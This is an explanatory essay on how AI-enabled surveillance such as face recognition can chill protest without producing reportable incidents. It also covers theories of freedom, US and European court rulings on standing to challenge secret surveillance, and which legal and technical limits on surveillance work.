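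In the EU, the obstacle to reporting these harms is the definition of "incident". Draft guidance from the European Commission describes one as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, such as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or downtime, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). The guidance also mentions the proper functioning of democratic institutions as a shared interest, so harm to them might qualify, but accurate face recognition involves no such deviation. The reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026, but Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, so the duty may have little effect before then.

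The two American laws address a different danger. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the laws apply to only a handful of companies developing the most advanced AI. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A fall in protest injures nobody, and the company that supplied the cameras would probably not be covered.

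Another public database, the AIAAIC repository, lists issues separately from incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, report that it listed 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. They prefer a stricter definition, and object to an entry about smog from the gas turbines at an AI company's data centre because no AI application caused the smog.

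There are good reasons to require that a reported incident be a specific event. Two editors can agree that a car hit a cyclist on a certain Tuesday, match five news reports to the same crash and look for ways to prevent another. They would find it much harder to agree on when a city became less free, so a short list of incidents is not evidence that little harm has occurred.

### How a harm escapes the record

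The harm may be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. If each of the 20 missing protests would have drawn 500 people, the city lost 10,000 attendances, each of them one person who spent an afternoon elsewhere. Some of those people might not know that the cameras had influenced them. Paeth and colleagues warn that this kind of harm may be impossible to observe in any individual. They contrast it with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That scandal also harmed society, but particular families could say what they had lost.

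Harms that accumulate have no obvious date. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It says that harms without a single precipitating event are unlikely to surface in these sources, because both define an incident as a single event and AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise says that reporting favours acute events over harms that build up slowly or in private. Its classification included societal destabilisation and the erosion of trust in public information, but no incident was assigned to either. This is only weak evidence that such harms go unreported, because the study recorded at most one society-wide harm per incident. Both papers were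 describing the limits of their data, and neither measured how many slow harms were missing.

A slow harm can enter the record if it ends in an event. Jiao and colleagues describe the case of a 14-year-old who talked to a chatbot for several months and then died by suicide. They point out that every message could have stayed below a safety threshold. The death gave the case a date and brought it to public attention.

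Slow change also alters what people regard as normal. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline", in which each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the standard and so underestimated the long-term decline. Suppose the city's protests fell by 4 per cent a year instead of all at once. An annual report that compared each year only with the last would show about two fewer protests each time, too small a drop to cause concern. After ten years the number would have fallen from 60 to 40.

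Much of the harm consists of events that did not happen. A march that nobody organised has no route, date or attendance to report. It can't be recorded as a near harm either, because that category covers events that almost caused harm until something intervened, and here the harm occurred without an event. Police records include the arrests at a march but not the people who stayed away.

Errors, by contrast, produce incidents. Jiao and colleagues include one at a school near Baltimore, where a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed him. If engineers eliminated such mistakes, there would be fewer incidents even as more people came under surveillance.

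The harm may also result from a series of lawful acts. Imagine that the city council bought the cameras, the police allowed their use at protests, the transport authority shared its footage, and another department raised the fee for a march permit. Each decision alone might have kept only a few people at home. One criterion in the AI Incident Database is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible to answer, because it concerns a world that never existed.

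Finally, repression can silence the people who would report it. Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu collected online posts about protests in China and published regular tallies until the police detained them in 2016. A court later sentenced Lu to four years in prison. Anyone relying on their blog would have seen recorded protests stop abruptly, whether or not the protests themselves had stopped. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news over-represent dramatic events reported in English, so a country can look safer than it is when its press is afraid to report and works in another language.

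### What populations can show

Doctors almost never name air pollution as a cause of death. A London coroner did so in 2020, in the case of a nine-year-old girl with asthma. Researchers know that pollution kills from differences in death rates between populations that breathe different air. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, but it could not identify which of the deaths pollution had caused.

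The analogy is imperfect because governments register deaths but not abandoned protests. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how American pesticide monitoring combines information from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres because the harm is widely distributed. They suggest that AI may need a similarly wide range of reporters. A wider range would catch more wrongful arrests and data leaks, but it could still miss people who quietly stop attending meetings, because they show no symptoms a doctor could recognise.

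Exposure to surveillance is the easiest thing to count, because police can record the people they scan, the searches they run and the matches they receive. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of harms means little without a count of the opportunities for harm. If reported incidents double, systems may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may be using them. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but they lack a comparable rate for most other AI. Surveillance often has the reverse problem, because a police force could log every scan but nobody knows how many people those scans deter.

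Organisations that run a system may know much more about its effects than journalists do. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately, and they applied this method to conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, which they took to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Only six entries described individual cases. Almost the whole total came from a few entries that each covered many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, and an attempt to count people deterred from protesting might well produce a range that wide.

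Researchers can estimate the harm by comparing places and dates, as the studies of Chinese cities did. They can learn little from a single city. If protests occurred independently and at an unchanged rate, a gap as large as that between 60 and 40 would appear by chance in about one pair of years in 18. Real protests come in waves, so large gaps are more common. And if similar cities without face recognition went from 60 protests to 50, researchers could attribute only about ten of the 20 missing protests to the cameras. They also need a source that repression doesn't distort, so newspaper counts are risky where journalists are afraid.

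**Expert judgement.** Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, asks several thousand experts to rate countries on detailed questions. One question covers how freely people can discuss politics at home and in public, which is close to what a chilling effect would change. V-Dem usually seeks at least five experts for each question and country, and uses a statistical model to adjust for some experts rating more strictly than others.

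Political scientists disagree about how far to trust such ratings. In 2024, Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared them with things anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections and how many journalists are in prison. The countable measures showed little sign of the global democratic decline that experts had reported over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that countable measures miss much of what makes a country democratic, and that they had tested for growing pessimism and found little evidence of it.

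Countable measures are particularly weak for surveillance because most of them count events. A fall in the number of journalists in prison could mean that the government has become more tolerant or that fewer journalists dare to criticise it. Experts can take fear into account, but their standards may shift, because alarming news makes them gloomier or they get used to restrictions that would once have shocked them. A decline is therefore most credible when expert ratings, surveys and counts of behaviour all show it.

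An audit of capacity examines what a system would allow its operators to do, so it can take place before anyone is harmed. The auditor could ask how many databases the police can search together, how long they keep the results, and how quickly they could name everyone at a march. Repeating the audit every few years would also counter the shifting baseline, because the auditor could compare the latest result with the first. An audit doesn't show whether anyone has used this capacity or changed their behaviour because of it, so it can't replace the other measures.

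### Could any finding count against the claim?

A claim of harm that points to no specific incident may be impossible to disprove. If protests fall after cameras are installed, a critic of surveillance can blame the cameras. If protests rise, the critic can say they would have risen further without the cameras. If nobody complains, the critic can attribute the silence to fear. Someone who argues this way can explain any result and so predicts nothing. This objection is serious because governments could face endless demands to dismantle useful systems over harms that nobody can observe.

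Treating silence as proof of harm makes the claim untestable, but researchers can test a claim about populations if they specify beforehand what should happen. If face recognition deters protest, protests should fall more in cities that adopt it than in similar cities that don't. The fall should be larger where people know about the cameras and among groups with more to fear from the police. If a city removes the system, protest should recover at least partly, unless people have formed a lasting habit of staying away.

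The claim would be doubtful if large studies found none of these patterns. Small studies can easily miss a real effect. Suppose researchers compared 50 cities that adopted face recognition with 50 that did not, and each city would have 60 protests a year without it. If protests occurred independently, the study would detect a 10 per cent fall about four times in five. Because protests cluster, a real study would need more cities or more years. If several large enough studies found no difference, it would be reasonable to conclude that any deterrent effect on the number of protests was small.

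Some findings already count against simple versions of the claim. The Hong Kong survey, for example, found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. Statements about capacity are even easier to test, since an auditor can ask the police to identify people in a crowd of volunteers. Researchers can compare cities only if somebody starts counting protests before the cameras are installed.

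## Is a person wronged by surveillance that never touches them?

A government can keep a file on someone for decades and never open it. Whether that wrongs the person depends on what freedom is. If people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, an unopened file takes away none of their freedom. If they are free only when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, the file may already have made them less free. The disagreement affects who can sue, because courts usually hear a claim only from someone who has suffered an injury, and American and European judges differ on whether living under secret surveillance is one.

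### The kindly master

The idea that freedom is the absence of interference goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, and Isaiah Berlin gave its best-known modern statement in a 1958 lecture. In the 1990s the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived a rival account, known as republicanism, which they traced to ancient Rome. It holds that people lose their freedom through domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never does.

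The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him work, marry and travel as he likes. Pettit and Skinner think he is plainly still unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. If only interference mattered, he would be about as free as an ordinary citizen. Kinder treatment would improve his life, but he would become free only if the master's power over him changed.

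Suppose a city's cameras record where every resident goes, the police keep the records for ten years, and nobody has yet searched them. If freedom is the absence of interference, the only residents who have lost any are those who know about the database and hold back because of it (the chilling effect). On the republican account, all residents are less free if any officer can search the records at will, because they then depend on the goodwill of the police, even if they have never heard of the database. After the Snowden disclosures in 2013, Skinner argued similarly that people lose their liberty when someone has the power to read their emails, whether or not anyone does.

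Defenders of the non-interference account can partly answer this objection. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a person's overall freedom depends partly on how likely others are to interfere. If there were a one in 1,000 chance each year that an officer would misuse someone's records, the chance over 40 years would be about 4 per cent, so even an unsearched database would slightly reduce that person's freedom. Pettit objects that a slave could then become freer by flattering his master, since flattery makes a beating less likely. Carter and Kramer reply that the flatterer has still lost the option of being rude without being punished. The two accounts therefore agree about most real databases and disagree mainly about those whose owners are almost certain to behave well.

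### Is everyone always dominated?

Almost anyone could interfere with you. A strong neighbour could break down your door, and a dozen strangers could overpower you in the street. Thomas Simpson made this objection to republican freedom in 2017, arguing that such freedom is impossible because a large enough group of citizens could always combine against anyone. If everyone is always dominated, then the fact that a database leaves people dominated is only a weak objection to it.

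Republicans answer that a power dominates people only if they have no control over it. The neighbour faces arrest if he breaks in, so he can't do it at will. Frank Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson that a crowd which might combine is not yet an agent with power over anybody. A police force is such an agent, so whether it dominates residents depends on who controls it. If officers need a judge's permission to search the city's records, an independent body checks every search, and the council can order the police to delete the data, the police dominate the residents much less, even though they hold the same records. A promise by the chief constable not to look would change little, because the chief could withdraw it.

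This reply makes domination a matter of degree, and republicans have no agreed standard for how much control is enough. A new government may also be able to repeal the controls. The theory also doesn't settle how bad domination is compared with other harms. Someone the police wrongly arrest has a stronger complaint than someone whose records no one has read, even if both are dominated. The republican account is most useful for explaining why safeguards matter before anyone has abused a system.

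### When other people's consent exposes you

Both accounts concern what surveillance does to one person at a time. In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), the political scientist Priscilla Regan argued that privacy is also a collective good, because it is hard for any one person to have much of it unless everyone does. Privacy is like clean air in this respect.

Information about one person is often information about others. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 people installed the app that collected the data, but Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people, mostly friends of those who had installed it. In 2018 Californian police identified a serial killer from DNA that distant relatives had put on a genealogy website. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated that year that a database covering 2 per cent of a population could contain a third cousin or closer relative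 of nearly everyone in that population.

Suppose 50 people share a group chat, and each has a 5 per cent chance of letting an app read their messages. If they decide independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them will expose the whole conversation. Each person who agrees gets the benefit of the app, while most of the loss of privacy falls on the other 49. Consent is therefore a poor safeguard, even when everyone who gives it understands what they are agreeing to.

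Watching a few people can also harm the group they belong to. Hadjimatheou, in *Surveillance, Democracy, and Protest in a Time of Climate Crisis*, argues that protest movements can't be reduced to the individual rights of their members, because people form and express political views through them. One British activist said that police stopped and searched anyone who approached her at protests, so she avoided talking to people. Newcomers whom the police never recorded might have found her unfriendly and not come back. Accounts like hers come from activists who had experienced heavy surveillance, so they show how surveillance can harm a movement but not how often it does.

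Treating privacy as a collective good explains why a legal system that requires an individual victim may overlook much of the loss. It doesn't settle when privacy should give way, because catching a murderer, which the relatives' DNA made possible, also benefits everyone.

### American courts want proof of injury

A plaintiff needs standing to bring a case in an American federal court. Standing requires an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The challenged conduct must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it.

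In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a computer data bank of political activity that the Army had set up after helping to control riots in Detroit in 1967. Its information came mainly from the news media, but intelligence agents also attended public meetings and reported who spoke. Activists sued, claiming that the system's existence deterred people from exercising their right to free speech. By five votes to four, the court refused to hear the claim, holding that a "subjective chill" was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one. In earlier cases about chilling effects, the government had imposed some rule or requirement on people, whereas here it had only gathered information. The activists' lawyer had also weakened their case by saying that they were not themselves afraid and were suing for millions of less courageous Americans.

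The majority feared that judges would become "virtually continuing monitors" of the executive, a job it thought belonged to Congress. The facts gave this view some support, because the Army had destroyed many of the records after Congress began to investigate. Justice William Douglas replied in dissent that people should not have to lose a job or a reputation before they could sue. He thought that requiring this would in practice put all surveillance beyond the reach of the courts. He also cited a senator's finding that unverified gossip from the Army's reports had entered the files of people seeking security clearances.

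In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke regularly to people abroad challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without showing that each target was a foreign agent. They sued on the day it became law. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that they had no standing because interception of their own conversations was not "certainly impending". For that to happen, the government would have to target their contacts, use this law and not some other power, get approval from a special surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and catch a conversation that included one of the plaintiffs.

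Some plaintiffs had stopped discussing sensitive matters by phone or said they would have to travel to meet people. The majority treated these burdens as self-inflicted, since otherwise anyone could gain standing by buying a plane ticket. Justice Stephen Breyer thought interception very likely. One plaintiff, the lawyer Scott McKay, said the government had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients. The majority answered that the government had done so under an older law, so the new law could not have caused his precautions.

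Breyer is more convincing on probability. Suppose a lawyer has 200 relevant conversations, each with a 2 per cent chance of interception. If the chances are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that the government will intercept at least one. But the lawyer still couldn't prove which law the government had used, which the majority also required.

The closest case to the unsearched database is a 2021 Supreme Court ruling on TransUnion, a private credit agency that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them claim damages over the flag because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It rejected the others' claims over the flag, comparing the false entry to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer.

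### European courts accept the threat itself

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights heard a claim from five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor. They objected to a 1968 law that let the state secretly monitor post and telephones without always telling the people monitored afterwards, and that kept their complaints out of the ordinary courts. The German government assured the court that it had never monitored any of the five. The judges accepted this but held that it made no difference, because the law created a "menace of surveillance" for everyone who used the post or telephone, and that menace already interfered with their right to private life and correspondence.

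Normally, nobody can ask the European Court of Human Rights to review a law merely because it exists. The judges made an exception because a secret measure could otherwise deprive people of a right without their ever finding out. The five lawyers still lost. According to the court's factsheet *Mass surveillance*, Germany's parliament was justified in considering the interference necessary.

Later rulings conflicted. Woods (2015), in *ECtHR case report and comment*, describes one line of cases in which applicants had to show a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services had intercepted their communications, and another in which the threat of surveillance was enough. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights tried to reconcile them. Zakharov, an editor who also led a press-freedom group in St Petersburg, had sued three mobile operators in 2003 over equipment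 that let Russia's Federal Security Service intercept any call. The Russian courts dismissed the case because he couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted his calls.

The European judges set two conditions for challenging secret surveillance without such proof:

- **Scope.** The law must be capable of affecting the applicant, either because it targets a group the applicant belongs to or because it covers everyone who uses a service.
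- **Remedies.** If people who suspect surveillance have no effective remedy in their own country, the applicant need not show any personal risk. If they do have one, the applicant must show that something about their situation puts them potentially at risk.

Zakharov met both conditions. The system covered every mobile user, and the Russian authorities never notified the people whose calls they intercepted. The available lawsuits required proof that was "virtually impossible" to obtain without such notice. Russia could cite only one case in which someone had proved an interception, and that person had learned of it from a criminal prosecution. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* reports that the court unanimously found a violation.

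The condition about remedies is close to the republican reply about control, because under it people need less evidence of danger when they cannot check the power over them. But the judges did not adopt the republican theory. They reasoned that the threat of surveillance restricts free communication, which is an argument about chilling, though they didn't require Zakharov to prove that he had held back. Likewise, American judges could believe that secret surveillance wrongs people and still think Congress should deal with it.

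On 17 February 2026, in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, the European Court of Human Rights extended the European approach from intercepted messages to human agents. The case concerned rules that let a state agency place secret collaborators inside private organisations and professions. These agents hide their work for the agency but may not use covert surveillance equipment (ACA-Europe, *Flash News*, 2026). Green Alliance, an association, had challenged the rules in Bulgaria in 2018 and failed. The European court held that the rules lacked minimum safeguards and that their mere existence interfered with the association's rights. It saw no need to ask whether the association was itself at risk (Strasbourg Observers, 2026). The judgment became final on 17 May. By contrast, the activists in *Laird*, who also complained of agents in their organisations, could not get a hearing.

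### What secrecy does to a case

In the United States, secrecy protects a surveillance programme from review, because the people best placed to object can't show that it has affected them. The *Clapper* majority denied this, noting that the surveillance court reviews the government's procedures, telephone and internet companies can challenge orders, and prosecutors must notify defendants before using the evidence. The notice requirement was weaker than it sounded, because the Justice Department didn't start telling defendants when evidence came from surveillance under the 2008 law until later in 2013.

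Leaks have sometimes supplied the missing proof. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge the mass collection of phone records because a document leaked by Snowden showed that the group's phone company had to hand them over. Even then, a case can fail. In 2017 an appeals court found that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had plausibly claimed the government was copying its internet traffic. But the case ended because the courts accepted that the government could not defend itself without exposing state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2023.

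A good argument for the American rule is that if the government had to tell a court whether it was watching each plaintiff, a terrorist could find out whether he was being watched by filing a lawsuit. Elected politicians can also investigate a programme without waiting for a victim, as they did with the Army's data bank, but only if they know what the agencies are doing. In March 2013, two weeks after the ruling that bears his name, the intelligence director James Clapper told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, but Snowden's documents soon showed that it did.

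In the European system, secrecy is a reason for review. The judges can examine the law and its safeguards without learning whom the government is watching, which avoids tipping off a terrorist, but they may have to judge a system without knowing how officials use it. In his separate opinion in *Zakharov*, *Concurring Opinion of Judge Dedov* (2015), the Russian judge acknowledged doubts about whether the court should review a law without first establishing that it had affected the applicant in practice.

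Review doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Zakharov waited 12 years from his first lawsuit to the judgment. Within weeks of the judgment, Russia passed a law allowing its Constitutional Court to declare such rulings unenforceable. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022.

TeachPrivacy, a privacy-training company, has published a proposal that would bring American law closer to the European approach. People could challenge a surveillance programme as too broad without proving that it had deterred them personally. Judges would strike down a programme that captured a substantial amount of protected speech and association unless the government had tailored it narrowly to a substantial interest. This test would suit a collective good better than requiring proof that a particular person was injured, but the Supreme Court would first have to abandon much of its reasoning in *Laird* and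 *Clapper*.

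## Which limits on surveillance work?

Limits on surveillance work best when someone outside the agency can refuse its requests, or when the data doesn't exist. Rules that an agency enforces on itself have a worse record. A law can restrict what a government builds, what its officials may ask for and how long they keep data, or it can create a body to review their work afterwards.

### Bans on building or using a system

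Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans several uses of AI. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. Another is police use of face recognition or similar tools to identify people in public places in real time.

The ban on police use has three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and looking for suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, officers can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. The Act doesn't cover national security.

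These bans took effect in February 2025, and the 2026 amendments left them in force. However, the Act classifies searching recorded footage for faces as high-risk instead of banning it, and the amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. Until then, the Act doesn't require police to get approval before identifying people in a recording of a march.

Hungary tested the European ban almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament prohibited Pride events and allowed the police to use face recognition to find people who attended. Privacy International (2025) calls this a direct breach of Article 5. Whether it is one depends on how quickly the police would match the faces, because the European ban covers near-instant identification but not a search of photographs days later. In June, about 100,000 or more people marched in Budapest, and the police announced that they would not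 penalise participants. The European ban may have helped, but such a large crowd would have been hard to punish in any case.

A narrower ban in Oregon had a clearer effect. State law there forbids the police to collect information about people's political views or activities unless it relates to a criminal investigation. In July 2020, Portland police livestreamed protests and zoomed in on the faces of people who, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, were doing nothing criminal. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* recounts that the group sued under the state law, and within days a judge ordered the city to stop recording protesters who were not engaged in crime. It helped that the police broadcast the footage, since perhaps nobody would have known to sue if they had recorded the protesters secretly.

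A local ban on face recognition also leaves other police forces free to use it. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had both restricted the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

### Warrants, and data that anyone can buy

Under a warrant requirement, the police must convince a judge that they have good enough reason to look before they get any data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, with about 100 points a day, without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so investigators generally need a warrant for such records.

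Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a much shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police were looking for a man who had robbed a Virginia credit union while apparently talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first supplied data on 19 phones, without names. Officers narrowed the list to three and asked Google for the owners' names, which included Okello Chatrie's.

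The Court ruled six to three that taking even a few hours of location data is a search. It left open whether geofence warrants are valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. These warrants name a place and not a suspect, so the police search everyone who was nearby. A federal appeals court in New Orleans has held that such warrants are always unconstitutional, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

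Neither ruling helped the man who brought the case much. An appeals court upheld Timothy Carpenter's conviction, and the trial judge in *Chatrie* admitted the location evidence, because the officers had reasonably believed they were following the law. Such rulings mainly restrain later investigations. In 2023, Google announced that it would move users' location histories from its servers to their phones. This left it with little to hand over, whatever the courts decided about geofence warrants, but Google could reverse the change, and other companies still keep similar records.

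Warrant requirements have a larger gap, because agencies still buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. In 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana closed it for its own police in 2025. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, warns that the government now wants to use AI to search the data it buys.

The gap also weakens other reforms. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits, told the Senate in January 2026 that changing one surveillance law would achieve little by itself, because agencies could use a more permissive law or buy the information (Goitein (2026)). If a warrant took an officer ten hours and a search of purchased data took ten minutes, a stricter warrant rule would mostly lead agencies to buy more data from brokers.

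### Deleting data and keeping it apart

A retention period sets how long an agency may keep data. Suppose a city's cameras read a million number plates a day. The system holds about 2,000 records at any moment if the police delete each one after three minutes, and 1.8 billion if they keep each one for five years. New Hampshire requires deletion within three minutes unless the plate matches an alert. The drawback is that detectives who learn of a murder a week later can't find out which cars passed the house.

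Exceptions can make a retention period much longer than it looks. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the provision at issue in *Clapper*, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The agencies generally delete unreviewed messages after about five years. But according to Goitein, the FBI can keep an American's message for 15 years if an agent has looked at it and not marked it as useful, and encrypted messages are exempt from the five-year limit. The National Security Agency is supposed to delete Americans' irrelevant messages when it finds them, but it rarely does so early, because any message might become relevant later.

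Purpose limits restrict what officials may do with data while they have it. The best-known European test of these limits involved SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. It could combine 17 categories of records, including work, housing, debts and benefits, to identify people for inspectors to investigate. The government kept the risk model secret.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it ruled that the law didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and the right to private life, because residents couldn't find out how the system had assessed them and the judges couldn't verify how it worked. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal, but the judgment didn't end the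 state's interest in combining data. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law on sharing and analysing data, which critics call "Super SyRI".

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits when US federal agencies can share personal records without consent, but it allows "routine uses", which agencies largely define for themselves by publishing a notice. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

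### Checking what officials did

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that American intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights activists, opponents of the Vietnam War and other political targets. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as encouragement to kill himself. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court. To monitor someone inside the United States, the government had to show the court probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent.

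After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush bypassed the court with a secret set of programmes called Stellar Wind. One of them intercepted conversations between Americans and suspected foreign terrorists without a court order, which Goitein calls a clear violation of FISA. Journalists exposed this programme in 2005. Congress then loosened the law, and in 2008 it created Section 702. The court approves the Section 702 programme's rules for up to a year at a time, but it does not approve individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025.

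When an American writes to one of these targets, the messages can end up in the database too, and the FBI can search it for that American's messages without a warrant. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The number of recorded searches has since fallen sharply.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
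|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383, or about 204,000 with repeats |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518, probably incomplete |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Much of the fall came after the FBI changed its software in June 2021 so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, rather than opt out. The 2021 figure also included about 1.9 million searches for possible victims of foreign hackers, which agents ran in large batches. Without those, the number of searches still fell by more than 85 per cent in a year.

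Defenders of the programme also credit the rules. House Intelligence Committee Democrats point to more than 50 reforms that Congress passed in 2024. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports that officials review every FBI search for an American and that 98.9 per cent comply with the rules. Agents involved in a breach lose access to the raw data pending a review.

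Goitein replies that most of the 2024 reforms wrote existing FBI practice into law. Agents had also been using a filter that let them pick out people in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI didn't count this as searching, so it kept no proper record, and a compliance rate couldn't cover the unrecorded searches. The Justice Department's lawyers identified the problem and told the court in 2024.

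The court's latest ruling might settle part of this disagreement, but the government hasn't released it. The court renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, and a US senator says the ruling "found major compliance problems". EPIC sued for the ruling's release in November, after a 180-day legal deadline had passed, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

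Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. An expiry date is a safeguard because supporters of a power must defend it or lose it. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's last approval runs out in March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target. Two senior senators have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

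Congress is still arguing about whether to renew FISA Section 702. Sledge reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

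In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the start, officials must justify each stage, and independent bodies must supervise the work and review it afterwards. Britain's old system failed partly because a government minister approved the warrants and analysts could use search terms linked to particular people without prior approval. Britain had already replaced that law in 2016 and added approval by a judge, so the judgment influenced the standard for other countries more than it changed British practice.

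### Encryption and searches that reveal only the answer

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries a message can't read it. When a grand jury demanded data from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal provided only the dates the account was created and last connected. It had no other data to give, so this limit on surveillance didn't depend on officials showing restraint.

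Even when messages are encrypted, a provider may still know who contacted whom and when, and a government can read the messages by breaking into the phone. Breaking into phones takes effort for each target, so encryption restores some of the difficulty of surveillance that once protected ordinary people. It also protects criminals, and it can prevent a company from detecting child abuse images that users send one another. Governments can pressure companies to remove it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups in Britain, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

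Other techniques let two organisations compare records without showing each other the whole set. Suppose the police want to know which phones were near two robberies, and a different company holds the records for each place. Both companies convert their phone numbers into values by the same public method. The first raises each value *x* to a secret power *a*, and the second uses a secret power *b*. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to what it receives. Since (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ, a phone on both lists produces the same final value. The other values look random and are impractical to reverse, so the companies can identify the phones on both lists without revealing the rest.

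In 2010, the FBI collected more than 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near a series of bank robberies to find the few that appeared near several of them. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum showed in 2014 that a cryptographic method could have found the overlap while keeping the other numbers hidden.

The method protects people only if somebody controls what it searches for. In 2021 Apple announced a similar system that would compare users' photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them. Critics objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as political posters, and the system would detect those equally well. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

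### Symbolic safeguards

A symbolic safeguard is a written procedure that changes nothing in practice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern among American employers, many of whom responded to civil rights law by creating policies and offices that looked like compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

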